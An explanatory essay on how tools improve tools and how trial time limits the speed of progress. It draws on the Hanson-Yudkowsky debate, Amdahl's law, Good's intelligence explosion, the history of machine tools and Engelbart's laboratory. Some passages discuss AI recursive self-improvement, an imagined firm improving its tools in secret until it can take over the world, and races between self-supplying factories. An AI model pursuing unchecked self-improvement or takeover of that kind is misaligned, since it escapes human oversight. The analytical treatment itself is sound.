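# How scientists and engineers improve their own tools, and how the time each experiment takes limits them

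## The tool loop and the time a trial takes

Scientists and engineers use tools to make many of their own new tools. When the new tool is better than the old one, the next can be better still. This cycle, the tool loop, has steadily widened the range of things that people can build, measure and test. Historians of technology and economists who study growth ask how strongly the loop feeds on itself, and lately so do people trying to forecast what happens when AI systems do AI research. The answer depends partly on the time per trial, measured from the trial's start to its result. A trial is one physical test of an idea, such as an experiment, a prototype, a chip sent for manufacture or a training run for an AI model. The time it takes may depend little on how clever anyone is.

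The economist Robin Hanson defined the loop in November 2008, at the start of a blog debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is slang for an AI that raises its own abilities very quickly.) In Hanson's terms, one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when improving the second. Some of these relations form a cycle, in which A aids B, B aids C, C aids D, and D aids A. Where the cycles are short and the aiding is strong, a whole set of tools may improve together quickly. Hanson thought that these bursts of mutual improvement usually end soon, and he counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He had in mind UberTool, an imaginary company that improves its tools in private until it can take over the world. The nearest real case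 he knew was Douglas Engelbart's computing laboratory.

A better tool can enlarge the set of designs, materials or physical conditions its users could try (the search space), speed up the search, or do both. Suppose a laboratory can make 1,000 alloys and tests one a day, so that trying them all takes just under three years. If a new furnace lets it make 10,000 alloys and a new instrument doubles the rate of testing, trying them all takes almost fourteen years. The laboratory is still better off, because the best of 10,000 alloys is probably better than the best of 1,000. Hanson made a related point about innovation in general, that many important innovations add to the things people can usefully change, and each addition creates new possibilities for growth elsewhere, but the growth rate itself has very rarely changed.

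### The feedback multiplier

The strength of a loop depends on how much further improvement each unit of improvement produces. This is the feedback multiplier, k. Yudkowsky gives the simple example of an optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions and makes them faster. A compiler is also a program, so a programmer can run it on its own code. Normally this produces only one gain, because the faster compiler makes the same changes as the slower one, just sooner. Yudkowsky therefore imagined a compiler with more possible speed-ups to look for than it has time to find, so that a faster version gets further through the search.

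Say the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster. It now gets 20% more done in the same time, so the second pass yields 1.2 times the original gain, or 24%. The third pass yields 1.24 times the original gain, which is 24.8%, and the fourth 24.96%. The increments are 20, 4, 0.8 and 0.16 percentage points, each a fifth of the one before. So k is 0.2, and the compiler's final speed, as a multiple of its original speed, is the sum of a geometric series:

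1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + 0.2³ + … = 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25

The gain from the compiler levels off at 25%, however many times the programmer repeats the exercise. Yudkowsky himself called the linear arithmetic unrealistic. By the same sum, for any constant k below 1, a first gain eventually grows to 1/(1 − k) times its original size. A loop that dies out can therefore still be very useful to the people who run it. The first gain doubles if k is 0.5 and grows tenfold if k is 0.9.

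When k is above 1, there is no such total. If k is 1.1, each increment is a tenth larger than the last, and after 25 rounds the increments are more than ten times their original size. Yudkowsky took the letter from nuclear physics, where k is the average number of neutrons from each split uranium atom that go on to split another. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago became the first to sustain a chain reaction. It reached a k of 1.0006 and its neutron intensity doubled every two minutes, whereas at 0.9994 the reaction would have faded.

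A single investment in better tools does not make a loop of this kind. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, imagines a friend who earns $100,000 a year, buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays annually. The friend's income rises once, to $100,500, and stays there. By contrast, an investor who holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest increases the holding by 4% a year for as long as those terms last. To distinguish the two cases, Yudkowsky suggests giving the investor an unexpected $10,000 and seeing whether later earnings speed up. The equivalent test for a tool loop is to give engineers their next generation of tools early and see how much sooner the following generation arrives. Hanson correctly objected in the comments that factors of growth can reinforce one another in a loop without any acceleration, as they do with the compiler.

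Measuring k in practice is hard because inventions differ too much to be counted the way a physicist counts neutrons. Economists instead use an elasticity, which is the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when the level of technology rises by 1%, with research effort held fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to AI. Its threshold is also 1, but it is harder to reach. At an elasticity of 1, technology grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. Above 1, the growth rate keeps rising, which the economists call self-sustaining acceleration. Below 1, the growth rate falls, although the level of technology can still rise. Because the two thresholds differ, anyone who says that a loop has crossed the threshold should specify which one. Compound interest at 5%, for example, has a k of 1.05, since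 each year's interest is 1.05 times the last, but an elasticity of only 1.

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates well below 1 for older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors. Research productivity, the rate of progress divided by research effort, has tended to fall in these industries, and firms have kept progress steady by continually increasing their effort. This is evidence that the loop is weak, or at least that it needs a growing supply of people and money from outside to run.

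How fast a chain reaction grows depends on how long each round takes as well as on k. At a k of 1.0006, a reaction needs about 1,155 rounds to double. Fermi's pile doubled in two minutes, so a round took about a tenth of a second on average. If each round had lasted a day, with the same k, doubling would have taken more than three years. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models a feedback loop with a delay, similarly concludes that AI research with plenty of people and computing power can progress fast while the loop is below its threshold, and that a loop above the threshold can start so slowly that it looks like ordinary acceleration. The speed of progress is therefore poor evidence of whether k is above 1.

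### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose a research group works in rounds. In each round it spends four days thinking about what the last result meant and what to try next, then waits six days for a trial to finish, so a round takes ten days. If new tools let the group think ten times faster, the thinking takes 0.4 days and the round takes 6.4. Thinking a million times faster instead of ten would save less than ten more hours per round, because a round can't be shorter than the six-day trial.

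This is a case of Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering. Amdahl (1967), writing at IBM, asked how much engineers could gain by having many processors work side by side. He reckoned that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary production runs did housekeeping on data, and that this work had to happen in sequence. Programmers might halve that share but would hardly cut it to a third, so housekeeping alone would hold a parallel machine to between five and seven times the sequential rate. The paper contains no equation. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, writes out the one that now goes by Amdahl's name. With waiting in the place of sequential computation, it becomes

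speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

where w is the share of the original time that the group spent waiting and s is how many times faster it now thinks. As s grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero, which leaves a ceiling of 1/w. The group above spends 60% of its time waiting. Thinking ten times faster speeds up its work by a factor of 1.56, and the ceiling is 1.67.

The result then depends on w, which varies a great deal between fields. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) describes a hypothetical chip-design project in which engineers spend 20% of their time producing candidate designs. Software that does this part 20 times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of only 1.235, and no speedup of this part alone could raise that factor above 1.25. Fields that need only computation are at the other extreme, and *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026)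 predicts that they will advance first as machine reasoning becomes plentiful, while a laboratory with physical experiments could run AI agents for millions of hours and make little progress because it cannot run enough experiments to use what the agents produce.

The slow part need not be a physical trial. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) also applies Amdahl's law to a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years. The paper supposes that 90% of scientific labor is routine execution, which machines can speed up, and that 10% is insight, which has to come in sequence because each breakthrough depends on understanding the one before. The speedup then can't exceed a factor of ten. The paper treats this as a match for Amodei's range, but it gives ten years, the slow end. Five years would require a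 sequential share of 5%, and the 90/10 split is itself an assumption. The paper's more interesting claim is that the delay lies in thinking, whereas most writers on the subject place it in the laboratory. Amdahl's law holds either way, so it can't be used to decide between them.

Gustafson objected to how people were using the law. At Sandia National Laboratories, he and his colleagues ran three physics programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. The sequential share of the work was between 0.4% and 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200, but they got 1,016 to 1,021. The formula assumes a problem of fixed size, whereas people with a bigger computer usually choose a finer grid or more time steps and let the program run about as long as before. The parallel part of the work then grows with the machine, while the sequential part hardly grows.

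Similarly, a research group that can analyze data ten times faster may plan a trial that yields ten times the data, and learn more from the same six days. This is another example of the larger search space. It helps less when a group needs the result of one trial before it can choose the next.

### Shorter trials, parallel trials and fewer trials

Faster thinking alone cannot overcome the limit set by trial time, but a group can get around it by running shorter trials, running trials in parallel or running fewer of them. Suppose the same group needs ten trials, one after another, to reach its goal. That takes 100 days at the old pace and 64 with faster thinking.

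If a better instrument cuts the waiting from six days to three, the project takes 34 days. This is the most direct way a tool can help, but how much time it can save depends on what the group is waiting for. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) points out that automation speeds up liquid handling and data collection, but biological processes often have timescales that nobody can reduce. Cells, for example, still need time to grow even if a robot fills their dishes in a minute.

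Running trials side by side does not shorten each one, but it reduces the number of times the group has to wait. If the group can do its ten trials in two batches of five, it waits twice instead of ten times, and the project takes 16 days, 12 of waiting and four of thinking. This is the largest of the three savings, but it requires five sets of equipment and trials that do not depend on one another's results. If each trial depended on the last, four of the five sets would stand idle. Coordination is another difficulty. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests that a shortage of research inputs has usually held technology back more than any inability to use those inputs in parallel. If automation makes the inputs grow very quickly, ways of dividing up the work may matter much more than they used to.

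The last option is to think more before each trial and run fewer trials. With careful enough choices, the group might need six trials instead of ten and finish in about 38 days. But the extra thinking also takes time. If the group spends four days thinking before each trial, as it used to, it gets what would once have been forty days' worth of thought, but each round takes ten days again. It then finishes in less than 64 days only if it needs six trials or fewer.

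Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers AI research, where the experiments run on computers, and finds it far from obvious that thought and experiments are complements, since researchers can make do with fewer experiments if they design and select them more carefully. If the two are complements, the supply of experiments will soon limit what a large increase in machine thought can achieve, and the feedback will die out. Much of the disagreement about how fast AI could speed up science is about whether thought can substitute for experiments, and the answer probably differs between fields.

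### A machine that redesigns itself

The British statistician I. J. Good described the most extreme form of the loop. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good wrote that this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

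Yudkowsky distinguishes human tool-making from AI self-improvement by noting that people who improve their tools do not improve their brains much in the process. Scientists have added to their knowledge and found better methods for getting more of it, including science itself, while the human brain has stayed roughly the same for ten thousand years. An AI system could improve itself through what looks like an ordinary programming task. If it writes a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, and its own memory uses the old one, it can install the new one and start the next task as a slightly better programmer. Yudkowsky was answering people who say that humanity is already in an intelligence explosion, and he wanted to reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for this narrower case, in which an AI system improves the system that does the improving. The term is still used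 loosely. Cunningham and colleagues note that some definitions would cover almost any technology in history, whereas Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "full recursive self-improvement" for systems that can build their own successors without people.

Closing the loop in this way does not guarantee that k is above 1. The compiler also works on itself, and it stops at 25%. In the 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program that could rewrite its own rules of thumb and even the rules it used for rewriting them, but it too stopped improving. Yudkowsky expected a loop of this kind either to stall or to explode, and thought anything in between was unlikely. Cunningham and colleagues dispute Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. They argue that it may not if ideas get harder to find, or if progress is limited by some input that the machines cannot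 supply.

Good's argument also leaves out how long each round takes. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the generation time and proves that capability cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. He illustrates this with an old toy model in which AI researchers run on the chips they design. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, so there have been infinitely many doublings by the end of the fourth year. If a factory needs six months to produce new chips, no round can be shorter than that. There are then only four doublings in the first four years, which make the chips 16 times as fast as at the start. After that, their speed keeps doubling every six months, which is very fast but ordinary exponential growth.

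Ord thinks a floor of some kind is likely. Among the loops that could contribute to AI progress, rewriting the software around a model takes seconds, improving the way developers train one takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. The quickest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI system better at research, and he expects their gains to run out early if everything else stays the same.

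## Machine tools that make better machine tools

Machine tools are machines that cut metal to shape, such as lathes, planers and boring mills. Their own parts are pieces of cut metal, so each generation of machine tools makes the next. A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutter that slides along a guide, and if the guide is bent, the piece comes out bent too. *Screw-Thread Cutting by the Master-Screw Method since 1480* notes that the lathe Henry Maudslay built in London around 1800 could transfer to the work only the accuracy already built into it. If toolmakers only copied, errors would build up and each generation of tools would be worse than the last. Toolmakers avoided this with a few methods that make parts more accurate than the tools used to make them.

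### Three plates

Most machine tools have parts that slide along a flat surface. A worker can test a surface by laying it against one that is already flat, but the first flat surface has to be made without a reference. With two rough plates, a worker can smear one with red pigment and oil, rub it on the other, scrape away the high spots that pick up color, and repeat until the plates touch all over. The plates may still not be flat, because a shallow dome fits a matching bowl. In a passage reprinted by the industrial history site Grace's Guide, the English toolmaker Joseph Whitworth explained that he solved this problem with a third plate, since no plate can fit both a dome and a bowl.

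Let a, b and c be the heights of the bulges in the middle of plates A, B and C, negative for a hollow. Two plates fit when their bulges add up to zero. If A fits both B and C, then b and c both equal −a. If B also fits C, then b + c = −2a = 0, so all three plates are flat.

In the 1840s, the London toolmaker Charles Holtzapffel described the work in *Instructions For Originating Straight Edges And Trial Plates Or Planometers*. Suppose plate A starts with a bulge of 3 thousandths of an inch.

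1. The worker scrapes B until it fits A, which gives B a hollow of 3 thousandths.
2. The worker scrapes C until it also fits A, which gives C the same hollow.
3. The worker puts B and C together. They touch only around the rim, with a gap of 6 thousandths in the middle, so the error now shows at twice its size.
4. The worker scrapes the rims of both plates by roughly equal amounts until they fit. An exactly even split would leave both flat. If B loses 3.4 thousandths and C loses 2.6, B ends up with a bulge of 0.4 and C with a hollow of 0.4.
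5. The worker fits A to B, compares A with C, and goes round again with errors of 0.4 thousandths in place of 3.

None of the plates is flat at the start. The worker only has to see where two plates touch and divide the correction about equally between them, and the error shrinks each time until it is too small for the pigment to reveal. *The Whitworth Three Plates Method* (Weinhoffer, 2017) gives a six-step version in which the worker rubs the plates together with abrasive between them. Whitworth told the British Association in 1840 that scraping was better, because a scraper removes metal from one chosen spot, whereas nobody can control where the abrasive goes.

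Short accounts of the method usually leave out that the worker also has to turn the plates. A plate can be twisted, with two opposite corners high and the other two low. *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces* shows that three plates with the same twist fit in every pairing if the worker always lays them the same way round. Turning one plate by 90 degrees brings high corners against high corners and makes the twist visible. CircuitousRoot, a reference site on old machinery, refers anyone who repeats the simple argument to Wayne Moore's *The Foundations of Mechanical Accuracy* (1970).

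Holtzapffel called the process tedious, because a worker who scrapes one spot too deep must scrape down the rest of the plate to match. He advised keeping one finished plate as a standard and using it to make others, which is far less trouble than starting again with three. A 1912 paper, *The testing of plane surfaces*, describes the same practice in the engineering trade.

### Correcting a screw

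A screw-cutting lathe has a lead screw, a long threaded rod that moves the cutter along while the work turns. Any error in the lead screw reappears in the screws the lathe cuts, so the first good screw had to be made without a good one to copy. Holtzapffel's *Section II On Originating Screws* describes how Anthony Robinson, a workman at the Soho works in Birmingham, made one seven feet long. He wrapped a cylinder in marked paper, cut a rough thread along the marks with chisel and file, and cast a soft-metal nut around it to guide the final cut. Maudslay preferred to press a slanted knife against a turning cylinder, so that the cut drew the knife along. He made hundreds of screws this way and built his first lathe with the best of them.

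He then corrected them. In *Maudslay's Methods Of Originating Screws*, Holtzapffel describes a seven-foot brass screw whose length was off by less than a sixteenth of an inch, or about one part in 1,300. Gears could hardly correct so small an error, because the lathe would need one wheel with 1,000 teeth and another with 999 to correct even one part in 1,000.

Maudslay used a lever instead. The lead screw carried the lever along the lathe. The short arm held the cutter, and the long arm, ten times the length, slid along a straight bar. When the bar was parallel to the screw, the lever didn't swing and the lathe reproduced the lead screw's error. To correct an error of a sixteenth of an inch, Maudslay could slant the bar so that one end was five-eighths of an inch farther from the screw than the other. The lever then swung slowly as it traveled and drew the cutter back by a tenth of that amount.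 If he set the bar wrong by a hundredth of an inch, the new screw would be wrong by only a thousandth.

The lever corrects only an error that builds up evenly. Maudslay used averaging to reduce irregularities between one thread and the next. He linked two lead screws and drove the cutter from the middle of the link, so it followed their average position. If one screw ran a thousandth of an inch ahead and the other was correct, the cutter was off by half a thousandth. He also turned the lead screw end for end and used different parts of it.

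In 1810 Maudslay and his friend Barton, using different methods, each made a 15-inch screw of the same pitch. The screws matched along their whole length when placed side by side, and both men thought them perfect. The instrument maker Edward Troughton then examined them through two microscopes of the kind used to read the scales on astronomical instruments, and found them full of errors. Both men went back to work. Maudslay later became known for a five-foot screw with 50 threads to the inch and a nut so long that it gripped 600 threads at once, which spread out the error of any single thread. Astronomical microscopes had exposed the faults in the earlier screws, and instrument makers used this better one to divide more accurate scales for astronomy.

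### From Watt's cylinder to a millionth of an inch

In 1765 James Watt thought of the separate condenser, which made his steam engine efficient. He then spent ten years trying and failing to build a profitable full-sized engine, largely because nobody could make a round cylinder. One 18-inch cylinder was three-eighths of an inch wider one way than the other, and he stuffed the gaps around the piston with cork, rags and old hats. The best boring machine of the time, which John Smeaton designed in 1769 for cannon, carried its cutter on the end of a long bar with no firm support, so the cutter followed the casting's existing hole even where it was crooked. In 1774 the ironmaster John Wilkinson ran a heavier bar through the cylinder and held it at both ends, so that the cutter followed the bar instead. By 1776 Watt's partner, Matthew Boulton, could report a 50-inch cylinder with no error as large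 as the thickness of an old shilling, perhaps a twentieth of an inch.

Wilkinson bought the first engine from Boulton and Watt's Soho works to blow air into his furnaces. The boring mill had made the engine possible, and the engine helped make iron for more cylinders. This loop increased output but did little for accuracy, because blowing more air into the furnaces did not make the mill's boring bar any straighter.

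The next gain in accuracy came from lockmaking. In 1784 Joseph Bramah patented a lock that required finer work than his men could do by hand, and in 1789 he hired Maudslay, then 18, to help him build machines for it. This work produced a practical slide-rest, a carriage that holds the cutter in place of the worker's hand. Maudslay set up his own shop in 1797. By about 1800 he had combined the slide-rest with a lead screw and a set of 28 gear wheels, so one lathe could cut from 16 to 100 threads per inch. He also had a bench micrometer that could measure differences of a thousandth of an inch.

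Whitworth went to work for Maudslay soon after 1825 and opened his own business in Manchester in 1833. His measuring machine needed both true planes and a good screw. IMechE's *Objects of Engineering* explains that the operator first put a standard bar with flat, parallel ends between the machine's two measuring faces, and then compared the object with it. The fine version had a screw with 20 threads to the inch, turned by a wheel with 200 teeth, which was turned by a dial with 250 divisions. One division on the dial moved the face by 1/20 × 1/200 × 1/250 of an inch, or one millionth of an inch. The machine could not determine the length of the standard itself. An 1877 book quoted in the Royal Society's *Millionth measuring machine* specifically calls it a machine for comparing lengths, and says that it suits the copying of standards.

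| Date | Example | Error, or smallest difference shown (inches) |
|---|---|---|
| before 1775 | Watt's 18-inch cylinder | 0.375 |
| 1776 | Wilkinson's 50-inch cylinder | about 0.05 |
| by about 1830 | Maudslay's micrometer | 0.001 |
| 1851 | Whitworth's measuring machine | 0.000001, in theory |
| 1856 | workshop fitting with Whitworth's gauges | 0.0001 |

Workshop accuracy improved roughly 500-fold in the 80 years between Wilkinson's cylinder and Whitworth's gauges, or about tenfold every three decades. The comparison is inexact because a 50-inch cylinder is much harder to make accurately than a small gauge. Wilkinson himself improved accuracy more than sevenfold, and it took him very little time once he had the idea.

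Cutting metal took only a small part of those decades. Much of the rest went into skilled handwork and training people to do it, so Ord's "generation time" was close to a human generation. Whitworth, Joseph Clement and James Nasmyth, three of the leading toolmakers of the next generation, all learned in Maudslay's shop, and Whitworth was 37 when he published his method for flat surfaces.

Progress also depended on other tools. In 1785 Watt invented a linkage to keep his piston rod moving in a straight line, because no machine could plane the flat guides that would have done the job more simply. Richard Roberts built a metal planer in 1817. According to Grace's Guide, planers then produced accurate flat surfaces at much lower cost than handwork. Some work only preserved existing accuracy, because plates wear with use. Holtzapffel told his readers to rub work over the whole plate instead of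 always in the middle, and to expect to correct the plates from time to time.

New methods also spread slowly. Owners kept old tools that still worked. One British lathe of about 1810, listed in Grace's Guide, made printing-press parts in Germany for 80 years, and at least one wooden lathe of a medieval type was still in use in England in 1879. Screw threads differed from shop to shop, so Whitworth collected bolts from workshops around the country, averaged their threads, and proposed a common thread in 1841. British industry did not generally adopt it until about 1860.

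Each improvement helped with the next, but this does not show that the feedback multiplier was above 1. Textile mills, railways and steam-engine builders needed better tools throughout, and they supplied the money and workers. Most general machine tools took their lasting form between about 1800 and 1840, and progress in England then slowed, which fits Hanson's view that bursts of mutual improvement soon end.

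### Machine tools that make smaller ones

In December 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman gave a talk at Caltech, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, in which he proposed using this loop to make smaller and smaller tools. An operator would move a pair of mechanical hands, and a second pair, a quarter of the size, would copy the movements. The operator would use the small hands to build a small lathe and other tools, then use those to build a third pair of hands, a quarter of the size of the second. Six such steps would produce tools at about 1/4,000 of the original scale. Feynman pointed out that a billion lathes of that size would need less than 2% of the material in one ordinary lathe.

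Feynman saw that errors would not automatically shrink as the tools got smaller. Suppose a ten-inch lathe is accurate to a thousandth of an inch, or one part in 10,000. If its quarter-size copy is also off by a thousandth of an inch, the copy is accurate to only one part in 2,500. After four such reductions, the accuracy is one part in 39. Feynman proposed stopping at each scale to regain the lost precision with the methods of Maudslay and Whitworth, rubbing surfaces together in threes to make them flat and working screws back and forth in nuts to even out the thread. He admitted that this would be long and difficult, and he invited his audience to find a quicker way. A billion tiny lathes could work in parallel, but the trials needed to build them would have to be done one scale at a time, because each scale needs the tools from the one before.

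Nobody built the chain of smaller and smaller machine tools that Feynman proposed. He offered $1,000 for a working electric motor that would fit in a cube 1/64 of an inch on a side, presumably hoping that it would take a new technique. An engineer, William McLellan, won the prize in 1960 by patiently building one by hand with tweezers and a microscope. Chip manufacturers found a quicker way to go from large to small, using light to print small patterns in one step.

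### A factory that supplies itself

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler proposed building up from molecules. Molecule-sized machines called assemblers would join reactive molecules in exact positions. The first assemblers might be made of protein, like the machinery in living cells. Drexler argued that assemblers could build almost any stable structure, including more assemblers, so a single device could carry out the whole cycle of tools making tools.

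Drexler also argued that engineers could "design ahead" by working on products for assemblers before assemblers existed. Physicists know the laws that govern such products' parts, and computers can simulate the parts, so a stock of designs could be ready when the first assembler worked. If a research group thinks for four days and then waits six for a trial, thinking during the wait would cut the cycle from ten days to six, as much as infinitely fast thinking would. But this works only if the next design does not depend on the trial's result, and a new machine usually has faults that its designer did not expect. Leonardo da Vinci sketched many machine tools centuries before anyone could build them well, and later toolmakers had to invent them again.

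Yudkowsky and Hanson debated Drexler's factory in 2008. In the essay "Total Nano Domination", Yudkowsky asked why no company or country had used computers to build better computers and leave the rest of the world behind. He answered that every computer maker depends on outsiders for chips, electricity and much else, and cannot improve what it does not make. In his view, a molecular factory could build its own solar cells and take raw material from its surroundings. Because the factory would supply itself, an improvement in one part could speed up all the others, and its owner could compound the gains without relying on the world economy.

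Yudkowsky also described a laboratory that announces a battery 50% better than any other. Today such a battery often never reaches production, because making it would require a new factory. If every factory could rebuild itself immediately, rival armies might have the battery within minutes. He argued that races between groups with such factories would be less stable, even if all the groups started at the same level.

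Yudkowsky gave two reasons why progress might still be gradual. The first was that a factory may make 50%, 90% or 99% of its own parts and still need an expensive chip from outside, so it can multiply only as fast as someone supplies the chips. Countries would pass through these stages at similar times, so perhaps none would suddenly acquire self-replication. The second reason was that the machines would need debugging. He found Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* properly cautious except in its assumption that a broken part fails visibly, at once and without side effects. Programmers control every bit in a computer, yet it still takes millions of programmers to make software do what people want. Design and repair would therefore limit the speed of progress even when manufacturing is nearly free.

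Hanson doubted that the factory would supply itself. In an older essay that he reposted the same day, he argued that futurists regularly overestimate how independent future systems will be. Drexler's plants would need to handle quality control, waste and error recovery without people, which he thought would take far better AI than existed. Five days later, his essay "Whither Manufacturing?" argued that no general law makes production increasingly local. For bulk materials, a plant's output rises roughly with its volume and its cost with its surface area, so a plant with eight times the output costs about four times as much, and each unit of capacity costs half as much. Shipping costs and the demand for variety favor smaller, more local plants, and the balance depends on the product. Manufacturers often do not know exactly how they achieve their quality, which makes it hard to hand the work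 to a machine.

Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed more in the comments than in their essays. Yudkowsky thought it very plausible that automation would increase gradually. Hanson agreed, but said that automated plants could still specialize and ship parts to one another. Yudkowsky replied that computers do most of their work locally on general-purpose chips, even though sending a task to a distant specialized machine costs almost nothing. He conceded that this didn't prove anything about factories.

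The history of machine tools gives Hanson some support. In its best years, Maudslay's firm came as close to making all its own machine tools as a Victorian workshop was likely to get. It built nearly all of its lathes, but bought most of its planing machines from Whitworth.

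## Engelbart's laboratory and the plan to improve the improvers

Maudslay's firm improved its tools while filling customers' orders. Douglas Engelbart, an American electrical engineer, planned a laboratory whose researchers would build tools mainly for their own use, so that each improvement would help them make the next. He joined the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California, in 1957. A biography from the Doug Engelbart Institute credits him with a dozen patents from his first two years there, for magnetic computer components and similar devices. By 1959 this work had earned him enough standing to pursue his own research, and the US Air Force paid for a study.

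### The 1962 report

The resulting report, *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), defines its title as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. Engelbart meant the ordinary professional problems of diplomats, lawyers, scientists and designers, whether they last twenty minutes or twenty years. One of his examples is an imaginary architect who designs a building at a screen three feet across, with help from a computer he calls his "clerk". The clerk draws the hillside site in perspective and works out that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. This was a strange way to use a computer in 1962, when few programmers even worked directly at the machine that ran their programs.

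Engelbart thought that people can handle complex problems only because their culture has given them four kinds of help. These were artifacts, meaning physical objects such as pencils and typewriters; language, including the concepts a person thinks with; methodology, or ways of organizing work; and the training that makes a person good at using the other three. He treated a trained person with all this help as a single system, and proposed redesigning all of it. A computer with a screen would be the new artifact, but it would achieve little if people went on working as before. He also doubted that intelligence was what limited how well people solved problems at the time.

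To show that tools affect thinking, Engelbart and his colleagues tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. They wrote more slowly and less precisely, had to make the letters larger if they hurried, and got tired after writing a short passage twice. Engelbart then imagined a civilization that had never had anything better to write with. Its people would keep fewer records and avoid long calculations, and they might never develop ideas that take a lot of writing to work out. The experiment showed only that a brick makes handwriting worse, but Engelbart said it gave his hypothesis a little intuitive support.

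Engelbart's case for a loop rests on a similar chain of effects. If a computer lets a researcher rearrange notes and diagrams quickly, the researcher can try more ways of organizing a problem and may arrive at better concepts. Better concepts let the researcher plan more complicated procedures, including procedures for handling notes and diagrams, and the chain starts again. He complained that most people who considered computers as aids to thought pictured only a "one-pass improvement", in which the machine helps them do what they already do.

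Engelbart expected another large gain from helping people with managing their own work, which they hardly notice doing. A person with a hard problem must also plan, schedule, keep records and check progress, and these tasks draw on the same limited attention as thinking about the problem. He compared this to a chain of contractors in which every layer of managers uses up talent that could have gone into production. Even a computer that helped only with the managing would free some attention for the problem. By Amdahl's law, though, a person who spends half their effort on managing can at most double their output this way.

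### Researchers as their own first users

Engelbart proposed to help computer programmers first because a programmer can work on a realistic problem alone, and it is easy to check whether the resulting program runs. Programs are also written in exact languages that a computer can process. Finally, the research itself would require a lot of programming, so a tool that helped programmers would speed up work on the next tool. He called this the regenerative feature of the plan.

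Engelbart recommended "turning loose" a group of four to six people to build tools that would help them program, focusing on the kind of programming their own research required. He thought they should build a rough version quickly and replace parts of it later, because working with it would probably show them that some of their early ideas were wrong.

Engelbart had previously recommended controlled experiments, with trained subjects and careful records. He now wanted only enough formal method to recognize an improvement and to compare two competing ones. He argued that if the tools worked, nobody would need sophisticated measurements to see that the group was writing programs faster, or finding faults sooner in other people's programs. If no gains were obvious "after a year or so", the group should become more scientific. This was a sensible way to start quickly, but it meant the laboratory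 would collect little evidence on how strong its loop was.

Once the first group had shown that the idea worked, Engelbart wanted to divide the program. One group would build tools for the researchers themselves, including its own members. Another would turn the results into practical systems for outsiders to use on society's most urgent problems. He later generalized this into three levels of activity, A, B and C, that any organization could have. A is the organization's ordinary work, B improves how it does that work, and C improves how it makes improvements. In a car company, A is building cars, B is redesigning the assembly line, and C might be giving the line's designers a faster way to test a new layout. Engelbart urged organizations, even competing ones, to share their C work because many of them had the same difficulties with it.

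Suppose a factory makes 100 cars a day, and its engineers find ways to make five more each year. After 30 years it makes 250 a day. Now add a C group that improves the engineers' methods, so that the yearly gain rises by half a car each year, from 5 to 5.5 to 6. After 30 years the factory makes about 468 cars a day, but the C group itself works no faster than it did at the start. If the C group also uses its discoveries on its own work, the yearly gain might rise by a fixed percentage instead. At 10%, the factory makes about 922 cars a day after 30 years. Engelbart's 1962 plan included this kind of self-improvement, since the group that built tools for researchers would also use them in its own work.

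### What the laboratory built

The US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) began funding the work in 1963, and NASA and the Air Force also contributed. For part of the 1960s the researchers shared a single display console. In *Human Intellect Augmentation Techniques* (1969), Engelbart told NASA that this was unsatisfactory, because people who are supposed to do all their work on a system need access to it. The laboratory then spent most of 18 months planning and building a system with many consoles.

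*A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart and English, 1968) described the laboratory's new system just as it was coming into operation. The system's twelve consoles, ten of them in researchers' offices, shared one computer with a disk that held 96 million characters. The laboratory had developed the software over five years on three earlier computers. William English, an engineer, had built the first mouse to Engelbart's design. In the laboratory's own tests, people pointed at things on a screen faster and more accurately with the mouse than with a light pen or a joystick.

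Users kept all their text in numbered outlines. They could hide everything below a chosen level, show only the first line of each entry, or jump to another entry by pointing at its name. A skilled user might change the view several times in a few seconds. The group wrote its plans, programs and reports, including the 1968 paper, in this form. Its members were also the subjects of the experiment, and Engelbart and English called their assignment "recursive" because they were developing tools that would make them better at developing tools.

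The system took some effort to learn. Along with the mouse, users could operate a small five-key keypad, which let them type short commands with one hand while pointing with the other. They pressed the keys in combinations, like chords on a piano. There were 31 chords, and the keypad became worth using after about five hours of practice. An annotated edition of *Douglas Carl Engelbart Developing the Underlying Concepts for Contemporary Computing* notes that the keypad never became as popular as the mouse. Engelbart had planned for training to be part of the system, but most people who later bought computers wanted to use them without training.

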